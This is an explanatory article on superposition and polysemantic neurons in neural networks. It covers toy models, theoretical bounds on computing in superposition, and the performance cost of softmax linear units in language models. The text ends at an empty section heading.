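# The performance cost of suppressing superposition in neural networks

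## What superposition is and how its removal is priced

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer uses overlapping patterns of activity to represent more concepts than the layer has dimensions. It is the leading explanation for why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes trained networks hard to interpret. Several research groups have trained networks to have fewer such neurons and measured how much performance the networks lost.

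A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, its activations. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in that list, to which the network applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (In an image network, a unit is a whole feature map, one detector repeated at every position in the picture.) A feature is loosely defined as a property of the input that the network represents, for instance "this text is French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated superposition in very small networks, considered three working definitions and leaned towards one on which a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. That definition assumes that superposition disappears in a large enough network, which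 is part of what the experiments have to test.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The paper finds it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together, though it does not rule out a deep commonality. If the common property were two round things side by side, such as eyes or headlamps, a pair of coins should also make the neuron fire, and paws would be hard to fit in. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, warn that in text a neuron may fire for the word form "bank" in passages about both lenders and rivers without having compressed two concepts into one unit.

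Superposition matters in practice because it makes networks harder to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into algorithms a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) observe that if all neurons were monosemantic, this would be about as tractable as going through the neurons and their connections one at a time.

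### Overlapping directions

Most of this research assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If feature *i* is present with strength *f*ᵢ and has direction **w**ᵢ, the activations are the sum

**h** = *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + … + *f*_d **w**_d.

A layer of width *m* has *m* dimensions, so at most *m* directions in it can be at right angles to each other. If there are *d* directions and *d* is larger than *m*, some of them must overlap.

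For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors at 120° to each other, so that the inner product of any two is −½. Projecting **h** onto the first feature's direction to read its strength gives *f*₁ − ½*f*₂ − ½*f*₃. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, this readout is −½ when it should be 0. This error is called interference, and it comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the one being read. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and **h** is zero, so no later layer can distinguish this input from one with no features.

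Such collisions matter less when features are rarer. Each feature is absent from most inputs, a property called feature sparsity. For example, most text is not French, and most pictures contain no dog's snout. Sparsity is why a network can perform better overall by storing more features than it has dimensions and tolerating an occasional error.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of superposition with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must read every feature back to a fixed tolerance, stated as the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. The second condition is needed because a network could have overlapping directions that nothing, including its own later layers, could separate. The degree of packing is the number of features that one decoder can read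 back, divided by the width. This ratio cannot exceed 1 in a layer that keeps its features at right angles.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity. It is a claim about feature directions, and it describes one possible cause of polysemanticity, which is observed in neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, cat and car, each on its own neuron, so that the activations are (*f*₁, *f*₂). Rotating this arrangement by 45° gives (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 on the first neuron and (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 on the second. Both neurons now respond to cats and to cars, so any test of individual neurons would classify them as polysemantic. Yet the two feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers the original activations. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why their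 definition refers to directions rather than neurons.

Neurons can also become polysemantic in other ways without superposition. Besides features that are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear representations and compositional representations that contain no separate features. A hypothetical example of a nonlinear representation is a neuron that outputs 1 for cats and 2 for cars. It responds to both, but neither has its own direction that could overlap with the other's. Bereska and Gavves add that noise during training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, may spread one feature redundantly over several units. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also appear in models with more than enough dimensions for their features.

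Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to be polysemantic. One example is a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. Because only linear operations surround the embedding, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix and put the inverse into the weights that follow. This changes the coordinates but leaves the model's outputs identical. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and there is no point in asking what a single one means. The embedding can still represent more features than it has dimensions.

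A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately changes this. In the rotated cat-and-car layer, an input with *f* = (1, 1) gives activations of (0, 1.41), which a ReLU leaves unchanged. An input with *f* = (0, 2) gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1.41), so the two inputs can no longer be told apart. In the unrotated layer, both would have passed through intact, and the network could also have thresholded one feature without affecting the other. There is therefore some incentive for features to align with neurons wherever such a nonlinearity is applied, which in a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) means the feedforward or MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues say in the softmax paper that a large enough gain from packing features together will outweigh this incentive.

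How much performance a network loses when its neurons are made monosemantic should depend on why they were polysemantic. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, the network could realign them without loss. It could also separate features that share a neuron by accident while other neurons are unused. But a layer that uses superposition has to drop some features if it stops overlapping them without getting wider. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Experiments that remove polysemanticity and measure the performance loss therefore provide evidence about its cause. If there is no loss, the network did not need superposition. A large loss is harder to interpret, because poor training could also produce it.

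Researchers have tried four main kinds of intervention:

- They replace the activation function with one that favours a few large activations over many small ones, as softmax linear units do.
- They add a term to the training loss that penalises units for responding to several features.
- They force activation sparsity, allowing only a few neurons, or one, to be active on any input. (Feature sparsity is a fact about the data; activation sparsity is a constraint or tendency of the network.)
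- They add units, so that features have less need to share.

### Three ways to state the price

The idea that interpretable models must perform worse is older than the study of superposition. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) defined that price as the trade-off with predictive accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treated interpretability as a constraint that limits training to a subset of the possible models. The best model in the subset can't fit the training data better than the best model in the whole set, but it may fit just as well if a good interpretable model exists. The argument doesn't establish how likely that is. The "interpretability tax" is the extra loss, parameters or compute that comes with making a model easier to interpret.

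Removing superposition would be trivial if performance didn't matter. One could replace any network with a linear regression, as the softmax paper remarks, and have something perfectly readable and nearly useless. According to the same paper, if a readable architecture performs slightly worse, a company that wants to adopt it has to spend more on training to recover the lost performance, which for the largest models means millions of dollars.

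The simplest measure is the loss gap at equal parameters, which is the modified model's loss minus the loss of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. For language models, the loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the modified model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than the ordinary model does. The gap is a precise measure, but it isn't enough to judge whether 0.1 nats is a lot.

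A modified model's effective size is the size of the ordinary model that reaches the same loss. It converts the gap in loss into a difference in model size, which has a known cost. Finding it requires a scaling curve, which shows the losses of ordinary models over a range of sizes. The example below uses invented round numbers.

| Parameters of the ordinary model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.50 |
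| 2 billion | 2.40 |
| 4 billion | 2.30 |
| 8 billion | 2.20 |
| 16 billion | 2.10 |
| 32 billion | 2.05 |
| 64 billion | 2.00 |

Suppose a modified model with 2 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.50, which is 0.10 higher than that of an ordinary model the same size. The table gives 2.50 for an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, so the modified model performs like an ordinary one half its size, a multiplier of 0.5×. Now suppose a modified model with 64 billion parameters reaches 2.10. The gap is again 0.10, but the ordinary model with that loss has 16 billion parameters, so the multiplier is 0.25×. The multiplier is lower because the curve is flatter there, and reducing the loss by a tenth of a nat takes a larger increase in parameters. The penalty therefore looks constant when measured by the loss gap but grows with size when measured by the multiplier.

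The same point holds for the usual form of a fitted curve, *L*(*N*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α, where *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is a floor that the loss *L* stays above at any model size. For a small gap δ, the multiplier is roughly exp(−δ / (α(*L* − *E*))), so a fixed δ corresponds to a larger proportional change in model size as *L* nears *E*. Elhage and colleagues trained language models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and in most cases a difference of 0.01 nats corresponded to about 5% of model size. At that rate, 0.1 nats would correspond to about 40%.

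The gap at equal compute accounts for how much arithmetic a model needs, which neither of the previous measures does. The experimenter fixes a budget of arithmetic operations, trains models of several sizes within it, and compares the best ordinary model with the best modified one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made this comparison over three orders of magnitude of compute in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and reported a small, fixed offset. However, they routed predictions through a layer of labelled concepts and did not try to make neurons monosemantic.

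A method can match ordinary models at equal compute but fall short at equal parameter count, or the reverse. Suppose a team widens its network to 4 billion parameters so that each feature can have its own neuron, but the network uses only a quarter of those parameters on each token. It reaches a loss of 2.50, the same as an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model that uses the same compute per token, so there is no gap by that measure. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter model reaches 2.30, so at equal stored parameters the gap is 0.20 and the multiplier is 0.25×. A different method might leave size and final loss unchanged but need twice as many training steps. It would show no gap at equal parameters, although the same training compute could have trained an ordinary model of twice the size.

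Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. This let them widen a model without increasing its number of nonzero parameters, and the wider models were both more capable and easier to interpret. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and running. Part of this gap comes from immature engineering, such as the lack of suitable sparse kernels and the many neurons that go dead in training, but Gao and colleagues doubt that networks of this kind will ever come near the efficiency of dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, still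 puts the compute requirement substantially above that of traditional training.

In exchange, Gao and colleagues got circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a given task, about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss. The models were not fully monosemantic. Some of the units they inspected responded to a single concept across all the training data, but others did not, and in the harder tasks concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous to a network whatever its design, or that their models, though thousands of units wide, may still have been far too narrow.

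## The argument that superposition is compression a network needs

The argument that a network loses performance if it gives up superposition has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The data contain more useful features than a layer has neurons.
2. Each feature is absent from most inputs.
3. Because features are rare, interference between overlapping ones costs little.
4. Each feature that a network adds lowers its loss.
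5. So a network that may not overlap its features has a higher loss than a network of the same width that may.

The trade-off already appears with two features and a single number to store them in.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent. Each is present with probability *p*, with a value uniform between 0 and 1, and is otherwise 0. The layer has one dimension, and the loss is the total expected squared error in reading back both values.

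A layer without superposition stores *x*₁ exactly and outputs the mean of *x*₂ for every input. Its loss is the variance of *x*₂, which is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

A layer with superposition stores the difference *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The readout estimates *x*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *x*₂ as ReLU(−*h*). If only one feature is present, both estimates are exact. If *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, then *h* = 0.5, and the estimates are 0.5 and 0, each off by 0.3. Whenever both features are present, each estimate is off by the smaller of the two values, and the square of this error averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability *p*², so the loss is 2 × *p*²/6 = *p*²/3.

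| *p* | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.0567 | 0.0133 |
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The shared layer has a lower loss than the dedicated layer whenever *p* is below 4/7. Its advantage grows as features become rarer, because the dedicated layer makes a large error every time *x*₂ appears, while the shared layer makes one only when both features appear together.

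Losses are comparable only within a row, because a lower loss at higher sparsity is no evidence of a better code. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.01, the dedicated layer's loss falls by a factor of about 30, even though the layer works in exactly the same way. The loss falls because most inputs are now zero and there is less to store.

All of the gain comes from the nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues work through a version with on/off features and find that the best linear estimate of either feature from the difference explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The same is true here, so the total loss across both features with a linear readout is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, exactly the same as the loss from dropping one of them.

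The result also depends on how important each feature is. If an error on *x*₂ counts for a tenth as much as an error on *x*₁, dropping *x*₂ adds little to the loss, and by the same calculation sharing has the lower loss only when *p* is below 0.16.

In their toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, the networks ignored the second feature, shared the dimension between the two features or gave it to the second feature alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for a version without bias terms and found that when both features are common and important, the best network uses another arrangement, in which it stores roughly their sum and can't distinguish them.

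### What larger toy models learn

Elhage and colleagues' main toy model compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions and is trained to recover them. It computes **h** = *W***x** and then ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**), where the columns of *W* are the feature directions and **b** is a learned bias. The loss weights the squared error on feature *i* by a chosen importance *I*ᵢ.

For a purely linear version of the model, the loss behaves like

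Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |**w**ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)².

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In a linear network, the penalty for overlap always cancels the gain from an extra feature, so the network keeps the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest. A ReLU reduces the penalty for overlap. When a single feature is active, any negative overlap produces a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove the effect of small positive overlaps too.

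With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the trained networks behaved as this account predicts. On dense data they represented the five most important features and ignored the others. As the features became sparser, the networks also represented less important ones, at first usually as pairs pointing in opposite directions, like *x*₁ and −*x*₂ above. At high sparsity every feature overlapped with others. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, networks used half a dimension for each feature they represented over a wide range of sparsities.

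Like a word embedding, these layers have no neurons in the proper sense. To study neurons, the same paper also reports results for networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic, meaning each responded to one feature. When each feature was present on 20–50% of inputs, three neurons stayed monosemantic and the other two encoded three features between them. Below about 8%, all five were polysemantic. At 4% and below, each of the ten features corresponded to a pair of neurons, matching the ten pairs that five neurons can form.

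Training did not reach these solutions reliably, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. The hidden ReLU also did not help with the task, which was only to copy the input, and the networks tended to learn solutions that bypassed it where possible.

The toy models also allow a direct test of the conclusion. An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss, removed the superposition but raised the reconstruction loss. Roughly speaking, it eliminates features below some level of importance. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated several of the experiments and found that the boundaries between regimes look quite different with other activation functions, so the amount of superposition depends partly on which activation function the designer chooses.

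### How well the premises hold in real networks

The toy models are built to satisfy the first, second and fourth premises. Their inputs have more features than dimensions, the experimenter chooses how rare each feature is, and the training target rewards recovering every feature. The results apply to real networks if those networks resemble the toy models.

Nobody knows how many useful features a real network has. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in well under one in a million tokens. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, estimate that large models have hundreds of millions of features or more. They rely on work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into sparse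 combinations of directions from a learned dictionary. The largest dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions, of which about 12 million were ever active. Shi and colleagues caution that the experimenter chooses the dictionary's size and that many directions may overlap or split a single feature, so the figure isn't a count of the model's features. It still seems very likely that text has more than a few thousand useful properties.

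The sparsity of individual features is easier to accept, and some indirect evidence supports its role in polysemanticity. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons, and they also detect more specific and therefore rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. The toy models predict this pattern, though depth could affect neurons in other ways.

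The harm from interference depends on how many features are present at once, and this number can be large even when each feature is rare. If each of a million features is present on 0.1% of inputs, a typical input has about a thousand active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for a version of the toy model with on/off features, in which the readout has to identify exactly which features are present. With *n* features in *d* dimensions and suitably spread directions, the readout succeeds with high probability on random patterns with up to the order of *d*/log *n* active features. If it has to succeed on every possible pattern, the guarantee drops to the order of √*d*. For a million features in a layer of 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, that is about 700 active features for random patterns and 100 for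 every possible pattern.

A related bound in the toy-models paper gives a compression ratio. When each feature is present on a fraction *p* of inputs, a layer can hold at most on the order of 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)) features per dimension. Ignoring constants again, that is roughly 20 features per dimension when *p* is 1% and 145 when it is 0.1%. A layer with one neuron per feature would need to be wider by that factor to represent the same features.

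Real features are not independent, and those that tend to occur together could interfere with each other often. Training seems to reduce this problem. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network ten dimensions to store two bundles of ten features each, where the features within a bundle always appeared together. The network placed the features within each bundle at right angles to one another, so that overlaps occurred only between bundles. Interference does little harm on average over the training data, but an adversary can choose an input that activates many overlapping directions at once. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled in the toy models as superposition formed.

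The fourth premise has the least support. In a toy model, recovering a feature lowers the loss by definition. In a language model, a feature helps only if later layers use it to predict the next token and the benefit exceeds the interference it causes for other features. If feature importance falls off steeply, a wide layer could have more neurons than features worth representing. Elhage and colleagues list the importance curve of real models among their open questions, and without knowing that curve, one can't say how much a network would lose by dropping its least important features.

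### From storing features to computing them

A layer of neurons also has to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested whether neurons can share this work by training networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs, which could now be negative. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the obvious solution uses two neurons per input, so 40 dedicated neurons would compute the absolute values of 20 of the 100 inputs.

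When the inputs were dense, or when each was present 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1%, a larger minority were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were. At the intermediate levels, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while the rest each responded to several minor features. So networks can learn to compute, at least approximately, on features that share neurons.

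Elhage and colleagues traced one of the mechanisms. A neuron has input weights of 2 for feature *a* and −½ for feature *b*, and output weights of ½ for *a* and 2 for *b*. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the output for *a* but wrongly adds 4 to the output for *b*. When *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the output for *b* and wrongly adds only ¼ to the output for *a*. Most of the interference therefore runs from *a* to *b*. A second neuron subtracts a large amount from the output for *b* whenever *a* is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

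In theoretical work, Adler and Shavit ask how small a network can be if its neurons are shared among computations. The network computes *m*′ logical ANDs, each of which is true when two given input features are both present. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise equals 0.

Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of *m*′ ANDs, with only its parameters changing from one list to another. There are at least *m*′! such lists, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, which is roughly *m*′ log₂ *m*′. A network with a fixed number of layers of *n* neurons each, and a fixed number of bits per parameter, has on the order of *n*² bits available, so *n* must be at least on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′). Equivalently, *n* neurons can compute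 at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. The bound holds even if the network may make some errors. They also give an explicit construction that comes close to the bound, assuming that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active at a time.

The table shows the resulting numbers for a million ANDs, with base-2 logarithms and all constant factors set to 1. They indicate only orders of magnitude.

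| Method | Growth with *m*′ | Neurons for 1,000,000 ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | *m*′ | 1,000,000 |
| Construction with shared neurons | √*m*′ · log *m*′ | 20,000 |
| Lower bound with shared neurons | √(*m*′ log *m*′) | 4,500 |
| Only storing which ANDs are true | log *m*′ | 20 |

Computing in superposition therefore takes far more neurons than storing in superposition, but it could still reduce the number of neurons by a factor of 50 or more. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle any list in the family, so a network built for one particular list may need much less.

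Superposition reduces the number of neurons a network needs but hardly reduces the information needed to describe it. A dedicated AND neuron needs only two nonzero input weights. Specifying which two of a million inputs it reads takes about 40 bits, so a sparsely wired network with a million monosemantic neurons can be described in about 40 million bits. The lower bound for any network is about 20 million. Superposition matters so much in practice because current hardware is efficient at multiplying dense matrices, and the compute this takes grows with the square of the network's width. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers use sparse wiring instead and require heavy compute on that hardware.

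*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of *m* inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. The AND of two inputs is estimated by averaging the neurons that read both. Other active inputs sometimes make these neurons fire too, but the errors mostly average out because few inputs are active and each neuron reads a different subset. For a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*, although the number of pairs grows as *m*². If the inputs are in superposition, the network needs about √*m* neurons. These widths can fall below Adler and Shavit's bound because the task is fixed in advance, with no list of pairs to specify.

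Such results describe what happens as *m* becomes very large and may be of little use at realistic sizes. The proof uses on the order of log⁸ *m*/ε² neurons for a maximum error of ε. Shi and colleagues calculate that with a million inputs, log₂⁸ *m* is already about 25 billion. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, so with constants set to 1, the shared construction would need 2.5 trillion neurons. Using one neuron per pair of inputs would take only 0.5 trillion. A tighter analysis might well reduce the number the shared construction needs.

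Real networks also have many layers, and small errors in one can grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the errors after each step, and argue that a network of width *d* could then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5. By that estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit about a million wide. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is so far only a proof sketch.

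### Whether training finds such codes

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a small network built to test this. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The inputs passed through a fixed random embedding, and a residual connection carried them around the neurons to the output. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

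Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The random embedding directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection mixes a little of each input into the outputs for others. This made the task equivalent to fitting ReLU(**f**) + *M***f**, where **f** is the vector of inputs and *M* is a matrix of small mixing terms. When they set *M* to zero, the advantage over the baseline disappeared, even when they started from a network already trained with the mixing. The lower loss therefore seems to have come from fitting the mixing term, although their curves are from single runs and they did not work out the full mechanism.

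Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's activation pattern onto the other's neurons switched the network's strongest output to the other feature. The best simple baseline without neuron sharing had 26 times the trained network's loss. However, the trained network's outputs were systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 where 1 would be correct.

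The difference between the two losses makes sense. Under squared error, an error of 1 on a single feature is as bad as errors of 0.1 on a hundred features. Under the fourth power it is a hundred times worse, so a network must keep every feature at least partly to get a low loss. The result is still a problem for the compression argument, because a layer with twice as many features as neurons, trained on squared error, learned monosemantic neurons and left out half of the features. The absolute-value networks did share neurons under squared error. Having too many features is evidently not enough for neurons to compute in superposition; the task and the loss also have to favour it. Language models train on cross-entropy, a different loss, so neither toy result settles what they do.

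There is better evidence that training can find some of the theoretical mechanisms. Adler and Shavit's construction routes inputs to overlapping groups of neurons, one group per output, and a follow-up study by Adler and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that all pairwise ANDs can already be read off a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, which suggests that training would need to change little. Their result also weakens the common practice of reading an AND off trained neurons as evidence that the network computes or uses it, since the same can be done with random neurons. Only an intervention on the trained neurons could show that the network computes or uses the AND.

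### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that a network needs polysemantic neurons to reach a certain loss can mean several things, depending on what one holds fixed:

- **At this size:** no monosemantic network with the same number of neurons reaches the loss.
- **At this compute:** no monosemantic network reaches it with the same amount of arithmetic, however many neurons it has.
- **At any size:** no monosemantic network reaches it at all.

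The compression argument supports the claim about size. The claim is provable in the two-feature example, because if the single dimension stores only *x*₁, it contains no information about *x*₂, and no readout can bring the loss below 0.0160 at *p* = 0.05. For real networks, the claim is as strong as the four premises, and it applies only to polysemanticity that comes from superposition.

The claim about compute is much less clearly true. Elhage and colleagues observe that neurons are not the fundamental constraint, because developers pay for arithmetic. In a standard dense network, more neurons mean more arithmetic, since every neuron runs on every input. Suppose instead that a network computed only the neurons that are active. A polysemantic neuron that responds to ten independent features, each present on 1% of inputs, would be active on 9.6% of inputs, or 0.096 activations per input.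 Ten dedicated neurons would average 0.100. The difference comes entirely from inputs where two or more features are present together, which are also the inputs where the shared neuron confuses them. If each feature were present on only 0.1% of inputs, the two amounts of computation would be almost identical.

No existing network limits its computation entirely to active neurons. Mixture-of-experts models come closer because they divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. They also mention preliminary comparisons in which superposition was not the best use of a given number of activations. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives neither the method nor the numbers for these comparisons, and they found no direct test of the prediction about mixture-of-experts models.

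None of this supports the claim that a network needs polysemanticity however large it is. A wide enough layer has a neuron for every feature that a given polysemantic network represents, and can do the same job without interference. The working definition of a feature in the toy-models paper already assumes this. If there are always more useful features to represent, the larger network may again do better by overlapping some of them. Superposition could therefore improve performance at every size, even though a wide enough network could match any given polysemantic one without it. It is still unclear how much wider the monosemantic network has to be, and whether training would produce it.

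## Softmax linear units: a language model that paid, and then seemed not to

Changing the activation function is the mildest of the four interventions, since it leaves a network's size, training data and loss function unchanged. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried it on language models of up to about 50 billion parameters. Their activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), at first made the models clearly worse. Adding one more operation brought the loss back to normal, and there are two quite different explanations for this.

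### How SoLU works

Language models often use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*), where the sigmoid is a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with *x*. Each neuron's factor depends only on its own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which takes the exponential of every neuron's input and divides it by the total for the layer:

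SoLU(**x**)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

The factors in a layer now add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the factors for the others. The paper illustrates this with three small vectors and rounds the results.

| Input | Output in the paper | Output to two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
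| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

With four neurons, the softmax linear unit mostly preserves an activity pattern on one neuron but shrinks a pattern spread equally across all four to a quarter of its size. This difference remains when the inputs have the same length. A feature vector of length 4 is reduced to 3.79 if it lies on one neuron, 1.89 if it is spread equally across two, and 1.00 if it is spread across all four.

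This works against superposition because a layer with more features than neurons has to represent some features as combinations of neurons, as in the five-neuron toy model. SoLU shrinks these combinations, so the next layer receives a weaker signal from them. Training should therefore favour putting at least the most important features on single neurons.

SoLU also weakens the signal whenever many features are present together, even in a perfectly monosemantic layer, which has no superposition to suppress. The outputs of a SoLU layer add up to a weighted average of its inputs, so their total can never exceed the largest input. If ten features are present at strength 4, each on its own neuron, GeLU passes on ten values of about 4, while SoLU passes on ten values of at most 0.4.

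The shrinkage is worse in wide layers. *Neuron to Graph*, a 2023 paper on explaining neurons automatically, analyses a six-block SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one neuron in such a layer has an input of 4 and all the others have 0, its output is only about 0.07, because each of the other 3,071 neurons adds 1 to the denominator. The input has to exceed 8 before the output is more than half the input. Training can make the input larger or push the other neurons' inputs below zero, but the layer's outputs are tiny at the start.

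### The price of SoLU alone

In preliminary experiments, models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the performance penalty was greater for larger models. A SoLU model would therefore need about 1.4 to 2 times the parameters to match an ordinary model. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so if the data grows in proportion to the model, matching performance would take about 2 to 4 times the compute. Both ranges are slightly too low, because the larger model would have a greater penalty. At the paper's usual rate of 5% of model size per 0.01 nats, the gap in loss would be roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats.

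Elhage and colleagues report this result in one sentence, with no loss curves, no list of model sizes, and no indication of how many models they trained or whether they adjusted the training to suit the new function. They say that the neurons in these models seemed much more interpretable, but give no count. A constant gap in loss could produce the trend with size, as in the earlier scaling example.

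The 30–50% figure measures the penalty from one particular activation function, not from monosemantic neurons in general. That function also weakens monosemantic neurons when several are active, and nobody knows how much polysemanticity was left in the models that had this penalty.

### The repair

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) is a standard operation in transformers. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the layer's activations, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each neuron. Elhage and colleagues hoped to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which made the complete function LN(SoLU(**x**)).

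With this addition, the penalty disappeared. At every size from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, the SoLU models performed as well as baseline models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. For the largest model, the figure was 1.01. In most cases, the loss differed from the baseline's by no more than 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. SoLU may have done relatively better in larger models, but the paper treats noise as a more likely explanation for the differences than any trend.

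The comparison should have put SoLU at a disadvantage, because the SoLU models used the baseline's training settings, which came from earlier work on similar models, without any tuning. With suitable code, SoLU's extra computation slowed training by less than 1%. In the largest models, which ran across many processors, the softmax and the LayerNorm each acted on blocks of neurons rather than the whole layer, but informal tests suggested that this made little difference.

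Equal loss can hide a weakness in one area, so the paper also compares the models on seven sets of tasks: Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and arithmetic. The results were similar on most of them, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline at TriviaQA. One might expect a model with less room for rare features to do worse at trivia, but a difference on one task out of seven is weak evidence that SoLU has less room.

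### Rating the neurons

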